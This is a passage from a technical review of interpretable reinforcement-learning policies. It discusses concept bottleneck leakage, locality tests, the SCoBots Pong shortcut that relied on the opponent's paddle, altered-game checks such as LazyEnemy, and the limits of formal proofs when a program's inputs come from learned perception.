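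To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known facts about each image out of the concepts and tested how well those facts could be predicted from the model's internal values. The table gives the percentage of uncertainty about these facts that the values remove beyond what the concepts already remove. It compares ordinary bottlenecks with the strictest version of the remedy, and also gives the accuracy of an autoregressive model, which decides from rounded concepts.

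| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal | Accuracy, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 89.9 |

In MPI3D and Shapes3D, the label is an object's shape, and the concepts are other properties that reveal little about shape. The ordinary bottleneck still predicted the shape correctly almost every time, so almost all of its success came through leakage. When the model could use only the concepts, its accuracy fell sharply, as it should when the concepts reveal so little about the label.

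The remedy worked much less well on photographs, removing only about a twentieth of the measured leakage on CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for varied images. The measure can also miss the most important information. With the mildest penalty, leakage on Shapes3D fell to 2.5% but accuracy stayed at 100%. The measure tracked only the colours of the floor and wall, so the model could lose those and still pass the shape through its concept values.

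Concept accuracy hardly changed in any of these comparisons. On the bird dataset it was 96.3% for the ordinary model and 95.8% for the strictest minimal one, so a designer could not have used it to tell which model leaked more. Interventions were more informative. When Almudévar and colleagues replaced several of an ordinary model's concepts with their true values, its error could rise, because the replacement also erased hidden information the model relied on.

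### Whether concept predictors look at the right place

A concept value that carries no information beyond the concept itself may still come from the wrong part of the image, as in the earlier example of a Pong network that infers the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. The value would be right most of the time, but the program would fail as soon as the opponent played differently.

Margeloiu and colleagues drew importance maps for concepts in the bird photographs. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. Training the model independently instead of jointly didn't fix the problem. They caution that the mapping methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different method and found that the model attended to the bird's eye for many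 unrelated concepts, and that a model could predict a property of a body part, such as bill length, without seeing that part.

The labels probably explain some of this. Koh and colleagues replaced each bird's attributes with the majority vote for its species, so a photograph with hidden legs still has a label for leg colour. A network can predict that label only by recognising the species or using something else correlated with it. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) supports this explanation. When every chest X-ray of the same class had the same concept labels, the model used nearly the same parts of the image for all concepts. The ground truth for a game object comes from each frame separately, which avoids this problem, but the ball and the opponent's paddle are still correlated.

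Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, replaced the inspection of maps with direct tests. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it. A predictor respects locality if its output doesn't change when the pixels outside this region do. Their strictest measure searches for the altered image x′ that agrees with x inside the region and changes the prediction for concept j the most:

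max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|

The first measure averages the result over the concepts. Because the search may produce images that would never occur, a second measure compares only real images with the same true value for the concept. A third uses a constant colour to cover the image region showing an unrelated concept and records whether the prediction changes.

They found that many commonly used models fail these tests, even on data that contain no misleading correlations to learn. In the comparison of real images, a single misclassified image can produce a value close to 1, so that measure mixes ordinary errors with reliance on the wrong pixels. The masking test is easier to interpret and would suit game screens, since OCAtari already supplies a box for each object. A designer could paint over the opponent's paddle in Pong and check whether ball_y changes. The tests examine only the predictor,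 though, and a value that comes entirely from the right pixels can still leak, for example if ball_y encodes the ball's speed.

### Concept bottlenecks for choosing actions

In reinforcement learning, f chooses an action instead of a label, and the reward replaces the correct answers. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained such policies for teams of agents in a simple cooking game. Joint and sequential training reached about the same reward. Substituting the true values for the agents' concept estimates made performance very slightly worse, which the paper interprets as a sign of some leakage. If the estimates had only been noisy, the true values should have helped.

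Somebody also has to decide which concepts a policy needs. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a question about which situations a policy may safely confuse. Let Q(s, a) be the expected future reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If two states have the same concept values, the policy must treat them alike, and the harm this can do depends on how far their Q-values differ. The abstraction error ε is the largest such difference:

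ε = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|, over all actions a and all pairs s, s′ with the same concepts

Their example has four states in a ring, where an agent can stay or move one step either way. The agent earns a reward of 1 in states 1 and 3 and nothing in states 2 and 4. If a policy's only input is whether the state's number is even, it can stay in odd states and move in even ones, which earns 9.5 on average with a discount factor of 0.9. If its only input is whether the number is divisible by 3, it can identify state 3 but can't distinguish state 1 from states 2 and 4. It therefore has to keep moving in all three, and earns 9.1.

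Raman, Milani and Fang prove that a policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value by relying on its concepts, where γ is the discount factor. The bound is loose, since with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 it allows a loss of up to 200, while Pong scores range only from −21 to 21. It is mainly useful for showing what to minimise. Their algorithm picks a fixed number of concepts from a larger bank so that the states left indistinguishable have similar Q-values. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs of states that call for different actions.

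With perfect concepts and a quarter of the bank to choose from, the algorithm beat the best of three simpler selection methods by 159% in CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, by 28% in the grid world MiniGrid and by 5% in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. The results also depended on how accurate the concept predictors were. In CartPole, three 95% accurate concepts gave a normalised reward of 77 out of 100, whereas no policy exceeded 43 with 85% accurate predictors. In MiniGrid, 95% accuracy was enough for a reward of 93, but in Pong it was not enough for near-optimal play.

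Average accuracy can be a poor guide. Raman, Milani and Fang prove that an adversary who chooses where the errors fall can make the two most different states look identical by flipping the concepts in a single state. A trained network's errors aren't adversarial, but they do depend on the image, as the detectors for Skiing showed.

In the mathematics of this work, concepts are either 0 or 1, but the experiments use logits, the unbounded numbers that a network produces before they become probabilities. According to an appendix, this is "to preserve information rather than rounding". The choice is reasonable for performance, but it lets through information that a yes-or-no concept is supposed to block. Most of the concepts are comparisons such as "paddle position > 0", and a network's logit for such a comparison tends to grow with the distance from the cutoff. A policy that reads the logit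 may therefore receive something close to the position itself.

In Pong, the difference between rounded concept values and logits could matter a great deal. Raman, Milani and Fang built 228 concepts for the game and found that they formed only 1,951 distinct combinations in 200,000 steps of play. A policy that reads rounded values would face at most 1,951 different inputs over those steps, and a reader could list its action for each. With logits, almost every frame can produce a new input. The Pong policy that reads the logits is a neural network with two layers of 256 units, so a reader would still need to distil it into a program to follow how it chooses actions. Because training was sequential, the reward did not shape the concept predictors, and any extra information in the logits was left over from learning the concepts.

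Training the predictors took 50,000 steps of play, which at 228 concepts per frame makes 11.4 million labels for Pong. In a simulator, code computes these labels automatically from object positions. On real video, a person who took 30 seconds to mark the ball and paddles in each frame would need more than 400 hours. Raman, Milani and Fang mention LICORICE, a method by Ye, Milani and others for learning concept-based policies when labels are scarce. Using fewer concepts also reduces the labelling, but only if the designer can select them beforehand, and the selection algorithm itself needs concept values for sampled states.

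### Concepts without names

One way to avoid labels is to let an algorithm find the concepts. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained agents to play Go on a 7 × 7 board, froze the network that reads the board, and grouped its outputs into 64 clusters with k-means. A new policy then receives only the current position's cluster number. This input can carry at most 6 bits per position, and it has no decimals that could carry extra information.

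Pravetz tested whether these concepts matter by replacing the cluster number with each of five alternatives in 500 positions. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. He also replaced the moves for one cluster at a time with random legal moves. This lowered the win rate from 100% to 90.6% for cluster 47, which covered 33.0% of positions, and to 51.8% for cluster 16, which covered 15.4%. Pravetz describes the 51.8% win rate as near the level of a random player, but he reports a win rate of 3.5% for a random player.

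The experiments confirm that the policy uses the cluster number, its only input, but they don't show what any cluster means. The clusters have no human names, and "cluster 16" tells a reader only that the board resembles others in the same group, according to a network nobody can read. The numbering depends arbitrarily on the starting point, and the groups themselves are only partly stable. Repeating the clustering with different random seeds gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.214, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement. Prism gives a short table from clusters to moves, but all of the opacity remains in the front end, which assigns boards to clusters.

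The bottleneck didn't measurably reduce performance in Go, where the main agent won 99.1% of games with it and 98.5% without. This is weak evidence that the bottleneck is harmless, because the opponent could evidently be beaten without telling positions apart. For another of Pravetz's agents, the network placed every position in the same cluster, so its policy had a constant input, and it still won 98% of its games. In the Atari game Breakout, the same method reduced the score per life from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. Pravetz explains that the clusters don't capture the ball's movement. There may also be too few clusters, since an eight-by-eight grid of ball positions would use all 64 and leave none to record direction.

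*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept" more loosely. It describes a concept bottleneck for teams of agents in which each concept is a learned vector and the loss uses no human labels. To keep the vectors from becoming arbitrary codes, Sun, Sun and colleagues train a decoder to reconstruct the agent's observation from them. This encourages each concept to hold as much information about the observation as possible, whereas Almudévar and colleagues penalise a concept for holding anything beyond its label. The two aims suit different purposes. A vector that can reproduce the observation is a good input for a network, but if a person names it afterwards, the name will describe only part of what it contains.

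### Neural routes around the concepts

Some designers accept that the concepts are incomplete and explicitly give the decision another source of information. Koh and colleagues discuss a model that predicts y from both the concepts and the image. They note that a person can't change one concept in isolation in such a model, because the image still influences the prediction through a side channel.

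Concept embedding models have a less obvious side channel. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p. The label predictor receives the mixture

p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

A person can see p and set it to 1. The label predictor then receives c⁺, which the network computed from the image and which can still contain any useful information about it. Parisini and colleagues conclude that this additional information is the main reason such models perform well, and that the models favour accuracy over interpretability.

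A residual layer makes the side channel explicit. The program reads the named concepts and also a vector r(x) that stands for everything else:

action = P(c, r(x))

Almudévar and colleagues propose a version of this as future work, with one extra unnamed value, r(x), to hold whatever the task needs beyond the concepts. The network then no longer has to encode that information in the named values, so a penalty could keep it out of them, and the reader knows which input to distrust. But if r(x) is enough for the task, training doesn't push the program to use the concepts. A program could read all of its named inputs but give them tiny weights, so that its output depends almost entirely on r(x).

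In a mixed policy, a readable program P and a neural network N each propose action probabilities, and a weight β between 0 and 1 combines them:

π(a | x) = β · P(a | c) + (1 − β) · N(a | x)

A network with a small weight in the mixture can still determine the action, so an average β of 0.9 doesn't show that the program makes 90% of the decisions. Suppose the program gives "up" a probability of 0.52 and "down" 0.48, while the network gives "down" a probability of 1. With β = 0.9, the mixture gives "up" 0.468 and "down" 0.532. The network changes which action is more likely because the program's probabilities are nearly equal. If a neural network computes β, the reader also can't tell in advance when the program will determine the action.

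A more informative measure is how often the most likely action stays the same when the neural part is removed. For a residual layer, one would replace r(x) with its average value instead. This share can still mislead because some decisions matter more than others. Cluster 16 in Pravetz's Go agent covered less than a sixth of the positions but accounted for almost half of the wins. A neural part that overrides the program in 5% of steps may do so at the moments that decide the game, so the reward that the program earns alone should be reported too. INSIGHT passes both checks in the sense that its neural actor works only during training and the formulas choose every action afterwards, so the network can then affect actions only through the coordinates.

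### Hard concepts and lost performance

Rounding each concept to yes or no removes the decimals that could carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues regard models with rounded concepts and independent training as free of leakage by definition. In Almudévar and colleagues' experiments on natural images, a model with rounded concepts was moderately less accurate than the ordinary bottleneck, by 4.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 2.1 on birds and 1.2 on animals. Another model with rounded concepts lost 11.5 points on CIFAR-10 but slightly outperformed the ordinary one on animals, so the loss of accuracy also depends on the method.

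The losses on MPI3D and Shapes3D were far larger, but informative. When a policy fails with hard concepts, the designer learns that the feature list is missing something, as Breakout's clusters were missing the ball's movement. The designer can then add the missing feature under its own name, if people can name it and a front end can learn it. With soft concepts, the same policy might play well, and the designer might not notice the gap.

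Many inputs to programmatic policies are quantities, which yes-or-no concepts represent clumsily. Locating a ball to within 10 pixels on a 160-pixel axis takes 15 comparisons, each of which the network must learn and the reader must keep in mind. Rounding the coordinate to whole pixels is often a better compromise. This limits the coordinate to about 160 values, or 7.3 bits. In a game that draws objects on whole pixels, a rounded coordinate can give the exact position. The network could still encode other information in errors of a pixel or more.

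Yes-or-no concepts have the same weakness. A front end can encode extra information in its errors, and a concept that is right 95% of the time leaves room for up to 0.29 bits per frame. Rounding can't prevent this, but the training method can remove the pressure to do it. If the front end learns only from concept labels, the reward doesn't influence its errors, and if the program learns only from true concept values, it can't come to depend on those errors. Independent training does both, but the program never sees the front end's mistakes during training.

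## What reading the program shows about what the system attends to

A person who can read a program can find out which features its actions depend on, however the front end computes them. Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree of a SCoBots agent for Pong and discovered that it largely ignored the ball. This had not been apparent from its score, and importance maps of neural agents with the same habit had made those agents appear to play sensibly. The discovery and the repair that followed are strong evidence that readable policies help people check an agent. But the agents took their object positions from the console's memory, so the check involved no learned perception.

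### A tree that compared the two paddles

Delfosse and colleagues first trained SCoBots without guidance, meaning that nobody removed objects or relations from the inputs beforehand. They then followed the tree's path for one frame of Pong. The tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, which suggested that the agent paid little attention to the ball.

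This strategy works because a simple script controls the opponent. Its paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so it follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues had a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between them was 0.996, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. An agent that stays level with the opponent is therefore nearly level with the ball most of the time. If the ball is at 82, the opponent's paddle at 80 and the agent's paddle at 120, comparing the agent's paddle with either of the others gives the answer "up".

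Researchers call a cue like this a shortcut, meaning it predicts the right answer in training but isn't the intended reason for it. Delfosse and colleagues compare the case with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When other researchers moved the coin, the trained agents still headed for the end of the level.

Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents prefer the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable cue. That may be true of agents that see the screen, but it's a weaker explanation for SCoBots, because OCAtari's memory method lists the ball even in some frames where it isn't visible. For SCoBots, the two cues may have been about equally good, with nothing in the reward to favour the ball.

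The unguided agents averaged 17.2 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 16.4 for a neural agent that learned from the screen and a human reference score of 14.6. A designer who looked only at scores would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

### Importance maps of Pong agents

Delfosse and colleagues also drew importance maps for neural agents that play Pong from the screen. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, all of which matter to a player trying to hit the ball past the opponent, but the same agents could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

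The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered to these agents. But an agent that used the paddle's position to aim away from it and one that used it to locate the ball could produce the same map. The tree is less ambiguous because it shows which two numbers the agent compares and what the agent does with the result.

Maps of different Pong agents also differ. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) examined an agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the map marked little besides the agent's own paddle and did not mark the ball. After the agent hit its winning shot, the map centred on the ball, although neither paddle could change the outcome by then. The study concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability.

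*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that the explanations drawn from them are often subjective and impossible to refute. It recommends using the maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by altering the game. TU Darmstadt's web page on the research behind SCoBots, *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*, says more bluntly that "heatmaps are not enough."

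Conclusions about other agents drawn from a tree also need testing. A tree distilled from one SCoBots agent is not direct evidence about the neural agents that read pixels, which are separate systems. The tree gave Delfosse and colleagues a specific hypothesis that they could check by altering the game.

### Hiding the opponent or stopping it

Delfosse and colleagues used two altered versions of Pong. In NoEnemy, the opponent keeps playing but is invisible. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. On NoEnemy, the scores of both the neural agents and the unguided SCoBots fell to the level of random play.

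NoEnemy alone is weak evidence about the neural agents, because hiding a paddle produces images that weren't in their training, and a network might fail on such images for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. This objection doesn't apply to the tree, which takes no images as input. Hiding the paddle could lower the tree's score only if it also changed the object list. Relations with a missing object become zero, so the tree probably treated the two paddles as level in every frame.

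LazyEnemy, a game modification described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), answers most of the objection. It uses the paper's tool, HackAtari, which changes Atari games by overwriting the console's memory as the game runs. LazyEnemy reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, while the ball is moving towards the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. Every object stays on the screen and both paddles appear only where they could in ordinary play, so only the relationship between the opponent and the ball is new.

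Blüml and colleagues ran six neural agents that had been trained only on ordinary Pong. Each agent played 30 games with each of three random seeds. The table gives the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |

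Five of the six lost most of their score against an opponent that should have been easier to beat. IMPALA, which uses a larger network, kept most of its modest score, so the shortcut isn't inevitable for networks that learn from pixels. We can't tell from these figures whether IMPALA avoided it because of its network, its training method or chance.

Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score in an altered game doesn't prove that an agent learned the wrong strategy, since the agent may just adapt badly. They therefore looked for changes that make a game no harder for people. In an online study with 128 participants, each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version. People improved in 13 of the games, including Pong with LazyEnemy, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the agents' failure. Altered games have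 since become a common check. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trained agents on 13 Atari games, including Pong, and evaluated them on HackAtari's versions.

### When the two tests disagree

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, ran both tests on neural agents with different inputs. Some received the usual grey screen images. Others received images of the objects with the background removed, either in their original appearance or as plain boxes. A third group received a list of named values, such as positions and sizes, like the inputs to a readable program. All scored the maximum of 21 in ordinary Pong.

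| Input | LazyEnemy | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Grey screen images | −4.4 | – |
| Objects in original appearance | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| White boxes | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes coloured by object type | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes in separate layers by type | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of named values | −21.0 | −20.9 |

Hiding the opponent did not harm any agent that saw boxes, so a missing paddle doesn't necessarily confuse a network. But LazyEnemy lowered these agents' scores by 9 to 13 points, so they evidently relied on the opponent when it was visible, even though they could play without it. A designer who had tested them only by hiding the opponent would have concluded that they didn't use the shortcut. Scores for the boxes also varied widely around their averages, with 95% intervals from −2 to 20 for white boxes and from −1 to 20 for separate layers.

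The agent that saw a list of named values did worst, losing every point against the lazy opponent. Clean, named inputs don't keep an agent from learning a shortcut, and they may even make this one easier to learn, since they give the opponent's height as a single number. The agent that saw the objects in their original appearance lost only one point. Blüml and colleagues explain that convolutional networks, which process an image in small neighbouring patches, tend to rely on what happens close to the agent's paddle, where the ball bounces.

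Blüml and colleagues use this result to argue, correctly, that the Pong problem can be solved without named objects and relations. However, they knew which alteration to try because Delfosse and colleagues had read a tree. Blüml and colleagues' results also show that removing the background doesn't reliably help when the rules of a game change. In Freeway, changing how the cars behave lowered scores significantly.

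Neuwirth and Riley (2021) suspected this problem in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, three years before the SCoBots study, which calls it previously unknown. They had written their own version of Pong for an exhibit where visitors could play against an agent. Agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball often won 21 points, but did no better than random against a human or an opponent that followed the ball only when it was approaching. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an additional clue to the ball's position.

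When trained against the less predictable opponent, the agent at first never scored above 15 in 10,000 rounds of training. It did much better when the ball's diameter was 6 pixels instead of 2, and it could then compete against people. This supports the idea that the agent learns the shortcut partly because the ball is hard to see, a difficulty that a learned detector would also face.

### Removing the opponent from the inputs

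The readable design made the repair simple. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agents, so no feature, relation or branch could refer to it. The guided agents averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, about the same as the 17.2 before the change, and could also play when the opponent was hidden.

The agents lost nothing because Pong doesn't require a player to see the opponent. If the ball hits one of the outer three pixels at either end of the 16-pixel paddle, it leaves at a steep angle and the opponent often can't reach it. Delfosse and colleagues estimate that about 78% of such shots succeed. An agent can therefore win by meeting the ball near the edge of its paddle, wherever the opponent is.

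They also found a fix that keeps the opponent in the inputs. They added a reward for keeping the paddle's height close to the ball's, originally to help the agent score its first points sooner. Random play takes about 2,230 steps to produce a reward, and the extra reward reduced the time between winning shots to about 820 steps. Agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent either.

The repaired agent's success on NoEnemy is less informative than it looks. The program's inputs leave out the opponent, and the other positions come from memory, so hiding the opponent on the screen can't change them. The agent was therefore bound to do as well as in ordinary Pong, as long as the hidden opponent played the same way. If a neural network had supplied the positions from the screen, the agent could have failed the same test.

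### What a reader may conclude from the program

A person who audits a program for a shortcut wants to know whether an object affects the action. Let z = g(x) be the front end's features, and suppose that P never reads feature j. Then

P(z) = P(z′) whenever z and z′ differ only in feature j,

so changing that value alone can't change the action. The reader can establish this completely by inspecting the program, and it holds for every possible input, including situations that never occurred in training. No importance map or set of test games offers a guarantee of this kind.

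It doesn't follow that the object's pixels are irrelevant, because the front end might use them to compute another feature. To reach the stronger conclusion, the reader also needs to know that

g_i(x) = g_i(x′) for every feature i that P reads, whenever x and x′ differ only in the pixels of the object.

Together, the two conditions imply P(g(x)) = P(g(x′)), so the object's appearance can't affect the action in that frame. The second condition concerns only the front end, so reading the program can't show whether it holds. Locality tests of concept predictors check this kind of condition.

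With ground-truth objects, the second condition is easy to satisfy. The memory cell for the ball's height holds the ball's height, and editing the cell for the opponent's paddle doesn't change it in that frame. The SCoBots audit was therefore sound, but it relied on the simulator for object positions that would be hard to get from a camera. The opponent can still affect a repaired agent by returning the ball at a different angle, which is appropriate because the agent is then responding to where the ball goes.

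Reading the program has smaller limits even with perfect inputs. A feature can appear in a branch that the agent never reaches in play, so finding it in the program shows only that it could matter. Relations also need to be traced back to the objects they involve. A program that no longer uses the opponent's height still depends on the opponent if it uses the distance between the paddles. A claim that an agent "largely" ignores the ball is about frequency, so supporting it requires counting decisions over many frames or, as Delfosse and colleagues did, watching the agent fail in altered games.

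The audit also needs to cover the policy that will be deployed. SCoBots' trees are copies of neural networks, so a designer who deploys the network can't audit it by reading the tree alone. The two can choose the same action in almost every ordinary frame while using different features. This is a serious possibility in Pong, where comparing the two paddles usually gives the same action as comparing the agent's paddle with the ball.

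### A constructed example of a ball detector that follows the opponent

The following example is constructed, and no one has reported a detector that works exactly this way. Suppose a designer has made the repair and is left with a program that reads two features:

move up if ball_y < paddle_y, otherwise move down.

A neural network computes both features from the screen. It learned to predict the ball's height from recordings of ordinary games, in which the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.99. That is slightly below the value Delfosse and colleagues measured. Assume that both heights are spread evenly between 34 and 190, the range of positions they give, so that both have an average of 112. The network might then locate the agent's own paddle correctly but compute the ball's height as

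ball_y = 112 + 0.99 × (enemy_y − 112)

without using a single pixel of the ball. The square of the correlation is 0.98, so the opponent's paddle accounts for 98% of the variance in the ball's height. The standard deviation of the heights is about 45 pixels (156/√12), and that of the remaining error is 45 × √0.02, or about 6 pixels. With the measured correlation of 0.996, it would be only 4 pixels, about as large as the random errors in the distance between ball and paddle that SCoBots' neural agents tolerated.

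The usual accuracy figures might not reveal the problem. An error with a standard deviation of 6 pixels has an average size of about 5 pixels, or 2.4% of the screen's height, which is between INSIGHT's errors for the relevant objects in Pong with and without refinement by reward. An average error of this size can't rule out that INSIGHT's network found the ball this way, though it doesn't show that the network did. Drawing the predicted position on the screen wouldn't help much either, because it would be close to the ball in most frames.

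Suppose the opponent returns the ball and stops at a height of 60, as in LazyEnemy, and the ball heads for a height of 150. The network outputs 60.5 for ball_y, the program moves the agent's paddle up to about 60, and the ball passes 90 pixels below it. The program worked correctly on the number it received. The shortcut has moved from the tree, where Delfosse and colleagues could see it, into the network's weights, so someone who read the program would find no mention of the opponent and might reasonably conclude that the shortcut was gone.

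A good detector probably wouldn't depend entirely on the opponent's paddle, because training rewards smaller errors and a network that finds the ball can get well below 6 pixels. It more likely uses the ball when it's visible and the opponent's paddle when it isn't. Labels from OCAtari's memory method could encourage this, because a network trained on them has to predict a position even in frames where the ball isn't visible, and the opponent's paddle may be one of the best clues available.

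A detector that draws a box around an object has to find something at that location, so it can't easily report a ball in empty space. A network that converts the whole image into a list of coordinates, as INSIGHT's does, doesn't have this constraint. If the reward also trains the perception network, restricting the program could even make matters worse, because the network might then learn to encode the opponent's position in the ball's coordinates.

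The alternative repair could fail in the same way. If the extra reward depends on the distance between the paddle and the ball, and the network supplies the ball's height, an agent can earn it by following the opponent. Taking the ball's height from the simulator during training would solve this, but that isn't possible for a robot learning in the real world.

### The repair with a learned detector

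No published experiment seems to have repeated, with a learned detector, the whole sequence of finding the shortcut in a readable program, removing the opponent from its inputs and testing the repaired system against a lazy opponent. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agants* comes closest with DINSA. It gives shortcut learning as a reason for developing such systems, and its best rules for Pong used learned objects and a reduced list of relations. If that list left out the opponent, as the one for guided SCoBots did, the rules came from a repaired program. But their score of 14.4 was in ordinary Pong, where a detector that inferred the ball's height from the opponent could also have done well.

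DINSA's front end takes the ball's position from a box on the image, so the constructed failure is unlikely in its pure form. But the front end often missed the ball, and testing against a lazy opponent would show whether the rules work in those frames by using something other than the ball.

In INSIGHT, reading the program helped somewhat even though a neural network supplied its inputs. The formulas and their gradients suggested that the opponent's paddle mattered more than the ball. When a formula gives the opponent's position a large weight, the designer knows what to change in the game and can check with a single test whether the system relies on it. The network may still use information about the opponent if the program never mentions it, but then reading the program doesn't suggest a test.

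The same weakness appeared outside games, in the bird models that could predict bill length when the bill was not visible. A program that read "bill length" from such a network would also depend on other parts of the bird. It is reasonable to expect something similar in games, where objects move together in regular ways, but nobody has measured how common it is.

### How far to trust a program without the shortcut

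Delfosse and colleagues make a good case that their Pong results demonstrate the value of policies that are transparent by design. The tree led them to a fault that importance maps had made look like good play, and its named inputs showed them what to delete. A designer can discover the shortcut in an ordinary neural agent by testing it on altered games, as Neuwirth and Riley's experience shows, but can't fix it by deleting a line and has to change the training or the images and hope that the shortcut disappears.

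The argument against relying on such audits is that they can reassure people too much. The repaired Pong program looks finished, and its text would be identical whether ball_y came from the simulator, an accurate detector or the constructed detector. Someone who would have tested a neural policy carefully might test less after reading a short program with nothing wrong in it. The studies of Pong didn't examine how people behave after reading a program, so the example shows only that this could happen.

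How much weight to give each argument depends on how often a shortcut lies in the front end instead of the program. The Pong experiments can't settle this because they took their inputs from memory, which ruled out front-end shortcuts. Training probably finds a shortcut in the program more easily than one in the front end when the opponent's position is openly available, as it was to the unguided SCoBots. After a repair, any remaining shortcut is in the front end, so the audit is least informative when the program looks best.

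Breaking the correlation in the training data would address shortcuts in both the detector and the program. If the detector also learned from games with a lazy opponent, copying the opponent's height would produce large errors, and the loss would push the network to use the ball instead. Training the policy on these games would have a similar effect on the program. This shouldn't make the task much harder, since Blüml and colleagues cite earlier work in which deep agents trained on the altered versions of Pong did as well as those trained on the original. The designer has to know which correlation to break, and reading the program before it is repaired is one of the better ways to find out.

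## Formal proofs about programs with learned inputs

Supporters of programmatic policies often prefer them to neural networks because a person can read a short program and a computer can prove statements about it that hold for every possible input. In 2018, Verma and colleagues proved several properties of their TORCS programs, but they knew of no tool that could verify the neural policy used to find them in a reasonable time. One leading tool, Reluplex, had been tried on networks up to 300 units wide, and their neural policy had three layers of 600 units.

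A formal proof about a program takes the program's input features as given. If a neural network computes those features from a camera image, the proof covers the whole system only when combined with a guarantee about that network, which may be larger than the neural policy the program replaced.

Proofs about programs can depend on the choice of inputs even when no network is involved. *Scheduling That Speaks* proves that the gap between ProRL's best program and the best possible policy shrinks exponentially as the programs get deeper. But it defines the factory's state as the five concepts, so "the best possible policy" means the best policy that reads only those five numbers. The bound doesn't include any performance lost because the concepts omit information about the factory.

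### What the TORCS proofs cover

The acceleration program described earlier is

acceleration = 3.97 · (T − RPM) + 0.01 · S + 48.79 · (previous RPM − RPM)

where S sums T − RPM over the last five readings and TrackPos sets the target T to 0.44 or 0.40.

Verma and colleagues first proved that if every RPM reading lies between 0 and 1 and TrackPos lies between −1 and 1, the acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03. The steering command, which comes from a separate program, stays between −101.08 and 101.08. Hand calculation gives a maximum acceleration command of about 50.5, when RPM drops from 1 to 0 in one step, and a minimum of about −51.2, when it jumps from 0 to 1, so the proved bounds are correct but a little loose. Verma and colleagues concede that the bounds have little use in TORCS, which clips actions to a fixed range, but argue that they could be critical elsewhere.

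The other result concerns smoothness. If the sizes of six successive changes in RPM add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. To see why, let d₁ be the latest change in RPM, d₂ the one before it, and so on. As long as T stays the same, the command changes by

−52.77 · d₁ + 48.78 · d₂ − 0.01 · (d₃ + d₄ + d₅)

No coefficient is larger than 52.77, so changes that total 0.006 can move the command by at most 0.32. If T also switches between 0.40 and 0.44 in that step, this adds 0.16, for a total of 0.48, just under the proved limit. A similar theorem for a steering program limits the change in steering to 0.11 when six changes in TrackPos total less than 0.006.

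Both theorems are about sensor readings and commands, not the road, so they would still hold for a car with a broken tachometer. This limitation hardly matters in TORCS, because the simulator supplies the true engine speed.

### A small error in the engine speed

Suppose a neural network estimates RPM with errors that are independent from step to step and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. That is one hundredth of the range the proofs assume, and most people would consider such an estimate accurate.

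The newest reading appears in all three terms of the program, with a total coefficient of −3.97 − 0.01 − 48.79 = −52.77. The previous reading has a coefficient of 48.78, and the three older ones hardly matter. The error in the command therefore has a standard deviation of

0.01 × √(52.77² + 48.78²) ≈ 0.72

before clipping. In the earlier example, with the car off the centre line and RPM steady at 0.35, the correct command was about 0.20. On a throttle that runs from 0 to 1, the noisy estimates would shut the throttle completely in about 39% of steps and open it fully in about 13%.

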